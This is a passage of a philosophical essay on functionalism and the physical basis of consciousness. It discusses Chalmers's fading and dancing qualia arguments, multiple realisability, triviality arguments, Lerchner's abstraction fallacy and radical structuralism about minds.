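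Kanai and Ma object that treating the hardware elements as the units is an external choice, and that combinations of many elements might better capture a system's organisation. This is only partly fair to IIT, because IIT also allows units formed from groups of smaller ones, and its criterion for choosing among them is how much integrated information they have. Kanai and Ma disagree more deeply with IIT about scale. According to IIT, a system has an experience only at the scale where its integrated information is greatest. They allow that it might have experiences at several scales at once, so a simulated brain could support an experience whatever was true of the transistors underneath. They have no rule for choosing a scale, and they acknowledge that two systems may share an organisation at one scale but not at another.

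## How finely must functional organisation be specified?

If two systems can share an organisation at one scale but not at another, functionalists have to decide which scale matters to experience. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends a principle of organisational invariance, which holds that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation "at a fine enough grain" has qualitatively identical experiences. To specify an organisation, we list a number of components, the possible states of each, and how each component's state depends on inputs and on the previous states of all the components. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share such an organisation and are currently in corresponding states. The second condition is needed because a waking person and their sleeping twin could share an organisation while being in different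 states.

Chalmers takes a grain to be fine enough if it determines how the system is disposed to behave. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough and a coarser level might be too. But this condition seems too weak, because an organisation can have just one component. We could describe your brain as a single component with an enormous number of states, and the description would still determine your behaviour. A version of Blockhead with one sheet for each of those states would then be your isomorph. In his arguments, Chalmers preserves much more than this, because he keeps the organisation the same neuron by neuron.

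### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Suppose the principle is false, and a robot with silicon chips in place of your neurons has your organisation but no experience. We can get from you to the robot in small steps. First, surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that does the same job, using transducers to convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Then they replace a neighbouring neuron and connect the two chips without transducers. They continue until no neurons are left.

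Your experience must either vanish suddenly at some step or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron for a chip could turn a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers thinks this would require a brute discontinuity unlike any in the known laws of nature. Small changes in a nonlinear system can have large effects, but those effects still pass through intermediate values.

If experience faded, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red uniforms but sees a tepid pink. He complains about a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. He is conscious and reasons as well as you do, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded.

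John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which you realise that you are going blind but hear your own voice report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could account for this new belief, because the remaining neurons do just what they would have done without the replacement, and Searle wouldn't want to attribute the belief to the chips. This is a good reply if beliefs depend on how a system functions, and even many people who doubt functionalism about experience accept that they do.

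Some people are mistaken about their own experience, such as those with blindness denial, who believe they can see when they probably have no visual experience. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. But all our evidence that rational people judge their experiences correctly comes from people with biological brains. If biology matters to experience, replacing neurons might break the usual connection between experience and judgement without impairing reasoning. Joe's error would still be strange, but the human evidence gives us limited reason to rule it out.

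Chalmers also denies that his argument relies on the fallacy that a single grain of sand must be a heap because removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. He allows that experience could fade by degrees, but objects to what Joe would be like partway through.

### Dancing qualia

The first argument doesn't show that your isomorph has the *same* experiences as you. The isomorph might see blue where you see red. The people in between might see various purples, and they need not be badly wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument.

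Consider the points at which surgeons have replaced none of the brain, a tenth of it, two tenths and so on. Let E₀ be your experience of red, E₁₀ the isomorph's experience of blue, and d the size of the difference between two experiences, supposing that we can measure it. Then:

$$d(E_0,E_{10})\ \le\ \sum_{k=0}^{9} d(E_k,E_{k+1})$$

At least one of the ten steps must therefore account for a tenth or more of the difference between red and blue. Chalmers assumes that anyone who experienced such a step could notice it. So two systems differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Suppose you are one of them and the other is Bill, who has a silicon circuit where you have neurons.

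Chalmers imagines that surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch that puts either the neurons or the chips in control. When you flip it, you become like Bill, and the apple you are looking at looks blue instead of red. When you flip it back, it looks red again. Yet your functional organisation develops just as it would have done if you had left the switch alone, so you carry on as if nothing had happened. Chalmers thinks it is extremely implausible that your experience could change so much without your noticing, even though you were paying full attention. Pelczar adapts this argument to the case of Blocky, whose visual cortex can be replaced by a workbook.

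Counting the switch as an input doesn't reveal a functional difference. Write (x,n) for a state with the neurons in control and (x,s) for the corresponding state with the silicon in control. If f is the input that flips the switch, then:

$$(x,n)\xrightarrow{f}(x,s),\qquad (x,s)\xrightarrow{f}(x,n),\qquad b_{(x,n)}=b_{(x,s)}$$

The two states have the same complete future behaviour, so the minimal machine merges them, and f does nothing there. If your qualia would dance, experience must depend on a distinction that the minimal machine leaves out. Supporters of integrated information theory already accept that it does.

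Chalmers admits several gaps in his argument. Ten unnoticeable steps could add up to a slight change, such as from dark red to a darker red. Replacing half the brain at once wouldn't avoid this problem, because it might create a new person, who would have no change to notice. A change at the edge of your visual field might also escape your attention. And we can't swap in a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the rest of the brain, so the argument doesn't directly rule out that speed affects qualia. These gaps seem minor, since it would be odd for experience to depend on silicon only at the edge of vision or only for similar shades.

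A more serious difficulty is that you could notice a change only by comparing your present experience with your memory of the earlier one, and the switch leaves the processes that make this comparison functionally unchanged. You would therefore report no difference whether or not there was one. Chalmers agrees that we already know what you would report, so your report isn't independent evidence that your experience stayed the same. His argument depends on the premise that a rational, attentive person can notice any large change in experience.

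He defends the premise by pointing out that the brain's molecules are constantly changing, so if large changes in experience could escape our notice, our qualia might be dancing all the time. This is a strong reply to the view that any physical detail might matter to experience. It is weaker against the view that experience depends on how neurons work electrochemically, because ordinary molecular changes preserve that process and the switch does not.

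### Which differences make a different realisation?

A silicon brain is supposed to be a different realisation of the organisation your neurons have. In "Multiple Realizations" (2000), Lawrence Shapiro asked when two things are different realisations of one kind. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour aren't. Steel and aluminium corkscrews might not be either, if both metals contribute the same rigidity. But a corkscrew with a pair of levers removes the cork differently from one you simply pull.

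Shapiro argued that defenders of multiple realisability face a dilemma. If two realisers differ in the properties by which they perform the function, they are different kinds of thing, and we can say little about both except that they perform it. If they share those properties, they are not different realisations, however else they differ.

Chalmers's silicon brain seems to fall under the second half of the dilemma, because each chip contributes just what the neuron did. This doesn't threaten organisational invariance, which requires only that the silicon brain have your experiences, whether or not it counts as a different realisation. But it weakens Putnam's argument against identifying mental states with brain states, because an identity theorist could define the relevant kind of brain state broadly enough to include these chips.

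The first half of the dilemma is less convincing for psychology. Most of what is true of both the Divider and the Subtracter follows from the fact that they find the greatest common divisor. But if pain worked very differently in humans and octopuses, and still made both guard an injury, learn to avoid its cause and tolerate more pain when hungry, those similarities would go well beyond what follows from a bare definition of pain. Whether there are many such similarities is an empirical question.

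In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned this idea into a test. Two things multiply realise a kind only if:

1. One scheme of classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another scheme puts them in different kinds.
3. The features by which the second scheme separates them are among the features that make them belong together in the first.
4. The difference is more than the ordinary variation among members of the first kind.

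The third condition excludes the colour of a corkscrew, since colour doesn't help to remove a cork. The fourth excludes small differences in how well or how quickly things of the same design work. Here is how the test might apply to some computing devices:

| Pair | What separates them | Different realisations? |
|---|---|---|
| The Divider and the Subtracter | The operations by which they find the answer | Yes |
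| Two parity programs, one with an instruction that a jump always skips | An instruction that contributes nothing to the answer | No |
| Two chips of the same design that the maker sells in different speed grades | Ordinary variation in speed | No |

On this test, unreachable code doesn't even produce a different realisation, though a change of instruction set can. But the results depend on which classification schemes we compare. For example, an engineer who classified programs by how they respond to memory faults could count the error branch in program Q as part of how it does its job.

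Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, use "multiple realisability" in a weaker sense. A state in a less detailed description of a system is multiply realisable whenever several more detailed states correspond to it. Multiple realisability in this sense is true by definition and gives us no reason to think that silicon could do what neurons do. They cite Polger and Shapiro's warning that a state that can be realised in several ways can't necessarily be realised in every material.

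### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Both of Chalmers's arguments require a chip that has the same function as a neuron. Some people doubt that such a chip is possible. Chalmers replies that his principle would be true even if they were right, because it concerns only functional isomorphs. That is correct, but the principle would be much less interesting if only another biological brain could be a functional isomorph of a biological brain.

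Rosa Cao made the case for doubt in her 2022 paper, *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*. Neurons do more than receive and send electrical pulses. EuanMcLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, quotes her on ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP also affects signalling in several ways:

- Waves of calcium pass between astrocytes, which are a type of non-neuronal brain cell, by means of ATP, and these waves affect how neurons fire.
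- Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness.
- Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, which can alter a neuron's response to later signals in less than a second.
- Cyclic AMP also helps to control calcium levels, which strongly affect how much neurotransmitter a neuron releases.

This makes the gradual replacement harder than it sounds. Chalmers's surgeons remove the transducers between two neighbouring chips because the chips can exchange digital signals. But the neurons that the chips replaced also affected other cells by changing the fluid around them. The chips would have to keep absorbing and releasing the right chemicals for as long as any nearby neurons remained. Chalmers allows for chemical signals and says that the surgeons can replace glial cells, which include astrocytes, if those cells matter. So Cao's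 examples show that a chip copying only a neuron's pulses wouldn't be enough, but they don't show that replacement is impossible.

The final robot might not need any ATP. Once every cell that responded to ATP has been replaced, a number that rises and falls in the same way could have the same effects on the other components. This would preserve the organisation at a fairly fine grain, but not at one that included how ATP powers the cell's own repairs, since a number can't supply energy. Cao's argument therefore leads back to the question of which of a neuron's activities belong to its mental function.

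In "Mind, Matter, and Metabolism" (2016), Peter Godfrey-Smith connects minds with the chemistry of living cells and argues against common assumptions about how easily minds like ours could occur in other systems. In later work he emphasises activity on a much larger scale. As Chandaria and colleagues explain, fluctuating ions in the fluid around neurons help drive rhythms that coordinate large parts of the brain, and Godfrey-Smith suggests that such patterns may help unify consciousness. A network of chips could exchange all the right pulses and still lack these patterns, in which case it would differ from a brain in its organisation as well as its materials.

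### When biology might matter in itself

Ned Block's proposal (2025), which Chandaria and colleagues call his "meat hypothesis", could go further. He distinguishes a functional role from its realiser, the mechanism that plays the role in a particular creature. In humans, certain roles and certain biological mechanisms always occur together, so we don't know whether consciousness depends on the roles, the mechanisms or both. A computer that had the roles might be conscious if the roles are what matter, but if the mechanisms matter, a simple animal that shares them might be a better candidate.

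Block supports this with evidence from evolution. Comb jellies may have been the first animals, and at one stage of life they seem to have an almost entirely electrical nervous system. Other animals with nervous systems developed electrochemical ones, in which electrical signals travel within neurons and chemicals usually carry signals between them. Only the electrochemical lineage has produced strong candidates for consciousness, so electrochemical signalling may be necessary for consciousness.

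This is weak evidence, because we can't infer much about electrical nervous systems in general from one lineage. Comb jellies also lack complex behaviour. If an electrical system can't easily support complex cognition, a functionalist can explain the same history without assuming that chemical synapses matter in themselves.

Two claims are easy to confuse here. Let F be the organisation that a functionalist thinks is enough for an experience, and let B be the property of having the right biology.

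- **Only biology can perform the function:** anything that has F also has B.
- **Biology matters beyond the function:** something could have F without B, and it would lack the experience because it lacked B.

Functionalists can accept the first claim. They would then expect only biological systems to be conscious, but would still explain consciousness by what those systems do. The second claim conflicts with functionalism. Cao's examples support the first claim, and Godfrey-Smith's large-scale patterns probably support it too. Block's distinction between roles and realisers allows for the second.

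If only biology can perform the function, surgeons can't build the backup circuit that the dancing qualia argument requires. Anyone who thinks they can build it, but that biology matters beyond the function, has to accept that flipping the switch could change your experience without your noticing, a result Chalmers finds highly implausible.

Block thinks that the mechanism in which cells release chemicals, receptors take them up and channels open may matter to consciousness. He doesn't think that particular ions are essential, since others might do the same work. But the mechanism is itself a pattern of causes and effects, and as Lycan pointed out, a realiser at one level can be a role at a lower one. If anything that followed the whole pattern would be conscious, Block's view is a very fine-grained functionalism. To go beyond functionalism, Block would have to hold that something could follow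 the pattern at every relevant grain and still lack experience because of what it was made of.

### Does the brain have software?

EuanMcLean considers a claim that many computational functionalists seem to make, which is that a practical computer could simulate a brain at some suitable level of detail and have the same conscious experience. That would require a description of the brain that is simple enough to run, contains everything relevant to experience and is causally closed. A description is causally closed if we can predict its later states from its earlier ones without using any details it omits. Let a(s) be the description of a brain in physical state s, and suppose that s₁ leads to s₂. A program P simulates the process at that level of detail if:

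$$P(a(s_1))=a(s_2)\quad\text{for every } s_1$$

This is possible only if any two brain states with the same description lead to states that also share a description. We needed a similar condition to merge the states of a machine. A description that includes only which neurons are firing doesn't meet the condition for brains, because two brains with the same neurons firing might contain different amounts of adenosine, and so different neurons might fire a moment later. If we add adenosine to the description, we may also have to add whatever affects adenosine, and so on. EuanMcLean thinks that a simulation of neural firing alone would need about 10^15 parameters, and that including all the relevant chemistry might make it impractical.

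He also argues on evolutionary grounds that brains have no clean separation between software and hardware. We separate the two so that many programs can run on many machines, but a brain only has to run one mind. Extra layers of abstraction also use energy. Evolution modifies what is already there, much as a hurried programmer makes small changes throughout a program instead of writing a separate module.

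Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that this argument asks for too much. If your building were heated to 20.1°C instead of 20°C, the tiny change in your brain's temperature would alter a few chemical releases, and you would soon have different thoughts. But you would still have the same mind and the same kind of experience. Similarly, a simulation that couldn't predict every thought might still preserve what matters, which Byrnes takes to be what the brain does robustly and by design, such as producing grammatical sentences or caring for children.

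Byrnes draws a comparison with the game Super Mario 64, compiled for two processors that store decimal numbers with different precision. After enough button presses, rounding errors will make the two versions diverge, but both are recognisably the same game. He concludes that the source code specifies an algorithm without specifying every detail of what happens. He prefers to describe the brain as a machine that runs an algorithm, and doesn't think we need to divide it into software and hardware.

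EuanMcLean answered that if the mind is the brain's software, the program should contain every detail of conscious experience. But he had already accepted that causal closure comes in degrees, and another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that ordinary computers don't have it perfectly either. A loose wire in a laptop can change what a program does, but we still say that laptops run software. Byrnes therefore seems right that imperfect closure isn't enough to refute computational functionalism.

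His reply doesn't settle how much biochemistry the robust patterns depend on. Seth Herd, who mentions a 23-year career in computational neuroscience, commented that most of the brain's complexity only maintains the flow of information between neurons, and that the rest should take fairly little computation to simulate. Cao's examples give some reason to doubt this. Robustness also seems a better guide to whether a mind is still yours than to what you are feeling now. An ache might depend on details that evolution never selected for, but it is still part of your experience while it lasts.

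### Five varieties of functionalism

Chandaria and colleagues argue that at least five varieties of functionalism disagree about the level of organisation on which consciousness depends. They extend Marr's three levels to five by dividing the lowest into three. Each theory has a critical level, the coarsest description that still contains every distinction relevant to consciousness. They choose five levels because existing theories disagree about which of these levels matters, and they allow that new theories might require more.

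Their definitions suggest different answers about the two changes made to the parity program:

| Level | What matters | Does unreachable code matter? | Does a new instruction set matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | No | No, unless timing counts as output |
| Computational | The algorithm | No, if the algorithm includes only steps that can occur | Only if it changes the algorithm |
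| Intrinsic causal structure | How physical parts constrain one another | Possibly | Probably, if the circuits differ |
| Organismic | How the system keeps itself going | Only if it helps with that | Only if it affects that |
| Organism and environment | How action and perception affect each other | Only through side effects such as timing | Only through side effects such as timing |

On a computational view, moving from the Divider to the Subtracter matters, but moving from a desktop computer to a phone need not. On the third view, whose main example is integrated information theory, the circuits matter and the instruction set is only a rough guide to them. Chandaria and colleagues describe a comparison by Findlay and colleagues between a network of four units and a computer of 117 units that gave the same outputs. The network had an integrated structure worth 391.25 of the theory's units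 of information, while the computer had less than 6. Unreachable code could matter on this theory because it changes the states of some memory cells, but only if those cells belong to the set of units that has the experience.

An organismic functionalist thinks that consciousness depends on activities such as regulating the body and avoiding death. The parity counter does none of this, so on this view neither change matters. But suppose a self-maintaining robot had a branch like Q's, which no ordinary input could reach but which would repair a damaged memory. Resisting damage is part of how an organism stays alive, so an organismic functionalist has a principled reason to include faults in the interface.

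Chandaria and colleagues treat Block's hypothesis as a restriction on which physical systems can realise the organisation at the five levels, rather than as a sixth level. They also acknowledge that a single critical level is an idealisation, because a theory might require conditions at several levels.

Describing a system at the computational level still leaves partly open how finely its functional organisation must be specified. Recurrent processing theory holds that an experience occurs when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Chandaria and colleagues first treat it as a computational theory on which purely feedforward networks are never conscious, because the pattern of causal connections is part of the computation. Later they hold that a deep enough feedforward network could carry out the same algorithm as a recurrent one, so a computational version of the theory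 should imply that either both are conscious or neither is. These claims can both be right only if "computation" is defined more finely in the first than in the second. If the loops are part of the algorithm, unfolding a recurrent network into a feedforward one changes the algorithm, and a computational functionalist can deny that the two networks have the same mind.

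## Could every structural difference be a difference of mind?

A functionalist who counts loops as part of an algorithm has to explain why the length of each wire isn't part of it too. Radical structuralism avoids this problem by counting every structural difference. It seems to have no defenders under that name. Even critics of functionalism who think a mind needs the right physical make-up generally allow that things built differently could have minds. Some arguments lead towards radical structuralism, though it would be unfair to attribute the view to the people who made them.

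### Is every coarser grain arbitrary?

Counting every structural difference as a difference of mind seems to be the only policy that needs no further reason. If we describe a brain neuron by neuron, someone can ask why we left out the synapses and, once we add those, why we left out the molecules. Chandaria and colleagues list five levels of organisation on which consciousness might depend, and theorists still disagree about which is right.

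But a radical structuralist has to make choices too. To list the structural differences between two brains, we have to decide whether the blood in a brain is part of it, and whether the exact position of each molecule counts or only which molecules it is bonded to. If exact positions count, a brain's structure changes whenever a molecule drifts, but a structuralist who counts only the bonds has also chosen a coarser description of the brain.

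A coarser grain can also have some basis in the system itself. Ma and Kanai mention Erik Hoel's measure of effective information as one way of selecting a grain. To calculate it, we put a system into each of its N states equally often and measure how much the state we chose tells us about the next one:

$$EI=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\sum_{t}p(t\,|\,s)\,\log_2\frac{p(t\,|\,s)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s'}p(t\,|\,s')}$$

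Suppose a device has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves at random to one of those three, and from state 4 it stays where it is. Its effective information is about 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states into one, the device has two states and always stays in the one it is in, and its effective information rises to 1 bit. The coarser description has the higher figure because the finer one includes distinctions that make no difference to what happens next.

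Effective information doesn't always favour a coarser description. Program P has a two-bit cell that can hold four numbers, and for any given input, no two numbers lead to the same next number. The description that uses all four numbers scores 2 bits, while one that records only whether the number is even or odd scores 1. There is also no theorem connecting effective information with experience, so a functionalist who uses it to choose a grain still has to defend that choice.

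Functionalists therefore haven't solved the problem of grain, but it doesn't follow that every detail matters. Doctors may disagree about the temperature at which a fever begins, but their disagreement doesn't make each hundredth of a degree a different illness.

### The slide to an exact duplicate

One commenter on *Against functionalism* points out that a steel wing and a bird's wing both generate lift, although they need very different amounts of energy. But steel can't burn as wood does, so some functions rule out some materials. Another commenter replies that each difference we recognise narrows the range of systems that could count as the same. Once we consider them all, we may be left with only the entire physical system.

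Let F₀ be the class of systems that we first count as having a certain function, F₁ the smaller class that remains after we admit that one physical difference matters, and so on:

$$F_0\supseteq F_1\supseteq F_2\supseteq\cdots\supseteq\{\text{exact duplicates}\}$$

This sequence need not continue until only duplicates remain. Each step needs a reason, and the reason for one step may not support the next. We exclude steel because its chemistry prevents it from burning like wood, but that gives us no reason to exclude wood of a different colour. Cao's examples work the same way. A chip that copies only a neuron's pulses leaves out the effect of adenosine on firing, so it doesn't do everything the neuron does. To exclude a chip that also reproduces this effect, we would have to find something else it leaves out.

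The commenter who raised the problem doesn't draw the most radical conclusion from it either. The commenter thinks it pretty likely that a silicon replica of a brain at the relevant level would be conscious, but denies that it would be the *same* consciousness as the original. Those are separate questions. If two copies of one program on two identical phones were minds, they would be two minds even with no structural difference between them. Radical structuralism makes the further claim that any structural difference would make them minds of different kinds.

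### Does function depend on an observer?

Physical structure seems to exist whether or not anyone describes it. If function existed only relative to a description, it would be a poor basis for a mind, since whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on how an observer describes them. This argument goes back to the triviality arguments of Putnam and Searle.

Putnam's version dates from 1988. Suppose a parity counter receives only ones, so it alternates between E and O. Over the same period, a rock passes through four physical states, r₀ to r₃. These all differ, because its surroundings are always affecting it slightly. We can now define two larger states:

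$$E := r_0\ \text{or}\ r_2,\qquad O := r_1\ \text{or}\ r_3$$

Under these definitions, the rock goes from E to O, back to E and then to O, and the laws of physics explain each change. We could define states this way for any finite machine without inputs, so the rock seems to implement them all. Putnam thought that requiring the right physical inputs and outputs would exclude the rock but turn functionalism into a kind of behaviourism, because we could still assign any internal states we liked to anything with those inputs and outputs.

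In 1992, Searle argued more loosely that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements had the same form as the program. He concluded that computation isn't intrinsic to physics. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), someone who knew how a rock's states mapped onto a program's could in principle connect a monitor to the rock and display the right picture. But the equipment that turned the rock's states into a picture would be doing the computation.

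Chalmers replies that the machine's rules must also hold for states and inputs that never occur, which is similar to Block's point about the bucket of water. The rock doesn't meet this requirement because our definitions cover only the four states it happened to pass through.

This reply needs a further restriction. Chalmers himself showed that an object with a clock and a dial would satisfy the conditionals for any finite machine without inputs, because we can assign a state to every combination of time and dial setting. A similar trick works with inputs. Suppose a printer marks each bit it receives on a strip of paper. We say that the strip is in state E if it shows an even number of ones and in state O if it shows an odd number. The strip then goes into the right state for every possible stream of bits, but it only records the bits, and whoever reads it has to count the ones.

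Chalmers therefore also requires a machine's states to have components, each with its own physical part. A counter that tracks both ones and zeros would need one part for each, so a single strip doesn't qualify. But someone could save the example by recording the whole stream on each of two strips. The problem is still unresolved. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) asks whether stronger triviality arguments can defeat such requirements and cites a recent triviality result by Sutter and colleagues.

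Kanai and Ma place a more promising restriction on realisation, requiring the computational states to be real divisions within the system. Whether the strip shows an even number of ones makes no difference to what the strip does next, whereas in a working counter the letter E makes the machine print "even".

### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that even a working counter computes only relative to someone's description. He distinguishes *discretisation*, in which a physical system settles into stable states, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts, from *alphabetisation*, the assignment of those states to a finite set of symbols. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but a computational description may count both voltages as the same symbol. Lerchner thinks that only a "mapmaker", an agent who already has experiences and concepts, can assign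 states to symbols. Consciousness would then have to exist before computation and couldn't result from it.

His main example is a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on how someone interprets them, the voltages could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. He uses this example against Piccinini's view that a mechanism's own organisation determines what it computes. He argues that the mechanism supplies the physical states, but an interpreter must assign their meanings.

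Lerchner is right that some computational descriptions depend on labels. Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

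The circuit computes "and" under the first set of labels and "or" under the second. Nothing in the circuit determines which word to use, but the pattern in the first two columns is the same either way. If the circuit responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, that is also a fact about the circuit. A mapmaker may have designed it to respond this way, but it would still do so if everyone forgot what the symbols meant.

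### Intrinsic computational functionalism

Ma and Kanai develop this reply into a position they call intrinsic computational functionalism. They accept that a mind can't depend on labels. If consciousness is computational, they argue, it must depend on an organisation that meets two criteria:

- **System-intrinsic instantiation (C1).** The relevant property stays the same when we rename the system's states and variables without changing how they affect each other. A triangle's angles meet an analogous test, since they don't change when we rotate the axes. Which side of a coin counts as "heads" depends on a convention.
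- **Causal-dynamical organisation under intervention (C2).** The system has several variables that constrain each other, and disturbing them has effects characteristic of that organisation.

Ma and Kanai use a metal strip that bends when it warms up to show why C2 requires several variables. Its response to heat is real and reliable, but the strip has no internal organisation in the required sense. A recording of a complex system also fails, because altering a moment in the middle doesn't change what comes later as it would in the original. A simple network that stores patterns can pass. If we disturb one of its nodes slightly, the others pull it back, and a larger disturbance can send the network into another stored pattern. Ma and Kanai don't think such a network is conscious. They offer the criteria as necessary conditions for a computational property to be relevant to consciousness, and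 other theories would have to supply whatever else is needed.

Their main argument against Lerchner is that he treats three kinds of choice as if they were one:

| Tier | What we choose | Example for a parity counter |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Labels | What to call the states | Whether high voltage means 1 or 0 |
| (ii) Partition and interventions | The system's boundary, its variables and the ways we may disturb it | Whether anyone can overwrite the cell |
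| (iii) Grain | The level of detail, using a measure such as effective information | Whether the cell has four states or two |

They concede that labels depend on an observer. Choices at tier (ii) involve theory, but they are choices of interface, and experiments can show them to be wrong. Once we have made those choices and adopted a measure, the system's own behaviour determines the grain. Lerchner could reply that a list of permitted interventions is itself an alphabet, but no experiment could show that someone was wrong to swap the labels 0 and 1.

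This seems enough to show that computation needn't be as arbitrary as a label. But Ma and Kanai admit that the choice of measure depends on what someone takes consciousness to be. On their view, what a circuit computes doesn't depend on an observer's mapping, but this leaves open which of the circuit's computational properties, if any, matter to a mind.

*From Maps to Metabolism* objects that physical restrictions on computation don't stop it from being abstract. If different mechanisms carry out the same computation, they share it, and restrictions only reduce the number of mechanisms that do. On this view, consciousness depends instead on metabolism and an organism's self-maintenance. The paper cites a robot controlled by living rat neurons, which showed no evidence of understanding. It concludes that living tissue isn't enough without the right organisation of the whole system, though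 a lack of evidence for understanding isn't strong evidence that there was no experience.

But different bodies also share metabolism. A mouse and an octopus both metabolise, although no molecule in one occupies the same place as a molecule in the other. If being a shared type makes computation unsuitable as a basis for consciousness, it should make metabolism unsuitable too. Real features of circuits can belong to a shared type, just as real features of organisms can.

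Radical structuralists therefore can't use the argument from observers to show that every structural difference is a difference of mind. They have to choose a system's boundary too. Even if every functional description depended on an observer, it would follow only that minds depend on something about physical systems other than their function. Lerchner himself allows that a synthetic system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious, so he doesn't think every physical detail matters.

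### Minds that survive structural change

A person's brain constantly changes in small ways, so if every structural difference made a different mind, nobody would have the same mind for a whole second. One of the commenters on *Against functionalism* argues that consciousness can't depend on an exact microscopic arrangement, because it continues through noise, changes of temperature and the rewiring that comes with learning.

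A radical structuralist can answer that a structural change produces a slightly different *state* of the same mind, not a different mind. This is much easier to believe, but it means that identity over time depends on some kind of continuity and not on sameness of structure. Suppose a running program is a mind, and a programmer adds lines to it that can never execute. The mind could survive the change, and the structuralist would be claiming only that its state was slightly different afterwards.

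The commenter also points out that alcohol and caffeine affect neurons throughout the brain, that fever changes the rate of neurons' chemical reactions, and that people can lose large regions of the brain and remain conscious. These examples show that *being conscious* doesn't require one exact structure, but fever and alcohol do change what experience is like. The commenter accepts this distinction between the presence of consciousness and its content. A radical structuralist could again reasonably answer that content depends on every detail even if presence doesn't.

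The amount of structural change is a poor guide to the amount of mental change. A small injury to the brainstem can cause a coma, while someone can lose much of the cerebellum and stay awake and able to talk. We explain this by what the damaged parts do, or by how they connect to the rest of the brain. Radical structuralism is consistent with these facts, because it doesn't specify how large each mental difference will be, but it doesn't help to explain them. A moderate structural view can do better by specifying which connections matter.

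### Could two people have the same kind of pain?

Suppose that human brains could differ in only a hundred independent yes-or-no respects, with each answer equally likely. There would be 2^100 possible brains, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and roughly 10^11 people have ever lived. The expected number of matching pairs among all those people would be:

$$\frac{(10^{11})^2}{2}\times\frac{1}{2^{100}}\approx 4\times 10^{-9}$$

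Real brains can differ in far more than a hundred respects. If every structural difference were a mental difference, almost certainly no two people would ever have had the same kind of pain or belief. A generalisation such as "people in pain try to avoid what caused it" would then not describe any single kind of state. Even one person's headaches on Monday and Tuesday would be states of different kinds, because the brain would have changed overnight. Radical structuralism rules out by definition that one nervous system could realise the same mental kind in different ways at different times, a possibility the philosopher John Bickle treats as an especially radical form of multiple realisability.

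A structuralist can't avoid this by identifying each mental state with a physical state of a particular brain, because that distinguishes only tokens of mental states, not types. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type of letter, "a". Token identity is the claim that each particular pain is a particular physical event, while type identity is the claim that pain in general is one kind of physical state. A functionalist can accept token identity, since each particular pain might be a physical event that counts as a pain because of its role. Your pain and mine are different tokens whatever theory we accept, so token identity doesn't support the claim that they are different *types*.

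Type identity doesn't lead to radical structuralism either. Someone who identifies pain with the firing of a type of nerve cell called a C-fibre groups together cells that differ in size, age and exact chemical make-up. *Functionalism and Materialism* points out that something is a neuron because of its function and structure at a level above the matter it is made of. An identity theorist therefore also ignores most physical differences, though not the same ones as a functionalist who allows silicon minds.

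A better answer for the radical structuralist is to replace sameness with similarity. No two people have exactly the same pain, but their pains are alike enough for psychology to generalise about them. Cardiology likewise generalises about hearts, though no two are identical. But the similarity has to be in the right respects. A person who has just taken a painkiller may be structurally more like their earlier self in pain than like anyone else who is free of pain. To group people correctly by whether they are in pain, we have to know which structural features matter to pain and give the others little or no weight. Psychology would then proceed much as it does now, and the radical structuralist would merely add that the differences psychology ignores are also mental, if only slightly.

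### Differences that nobody could notice

That addition is hard to support. Suppose that two systems, X and Y, have the same functional organisation, including everything that leads to their judgements about their own experience. If their experiences e differ because of some remaining structural difference, but their judgements J don't, then:

$$e(X)\ne e(Y),\qquad J(X)=J(Y)$$

Neither system could detect the difference by introspection. An engineer could find the structural difference by opening them up, but wouldn't learn whether their experiences also differed. The functionalist blog post *What is a non-functional account of consciousness supposed to be?* asks what such a difference in experience could consist in. A toothache signals a problem that needs attention, and redness makes something stand out. The post questions whether anything is left over once we have described everything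 an experience does.

Many people think that an account of what a toothache does leaves out how it feels, and asking them what the feeling does won't change their minds. A radical structuralist can also say that there are facts no one can discover. Functionalists are in a similar position, because reports can't establish that two functionally identical systems feel the same either, as the unfolding argument showed.

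The structuralist could offer indirect evidence. A cup of coffee noticeably changes how alert someone feels. A hundredth of a cup doesn't, but it is reasonable to suppose it has a small effect on experience that the person can't detect. So we already accept that experience can vary in ways too small for people to report, and perhaps tiny structural differences have tiny effects too.

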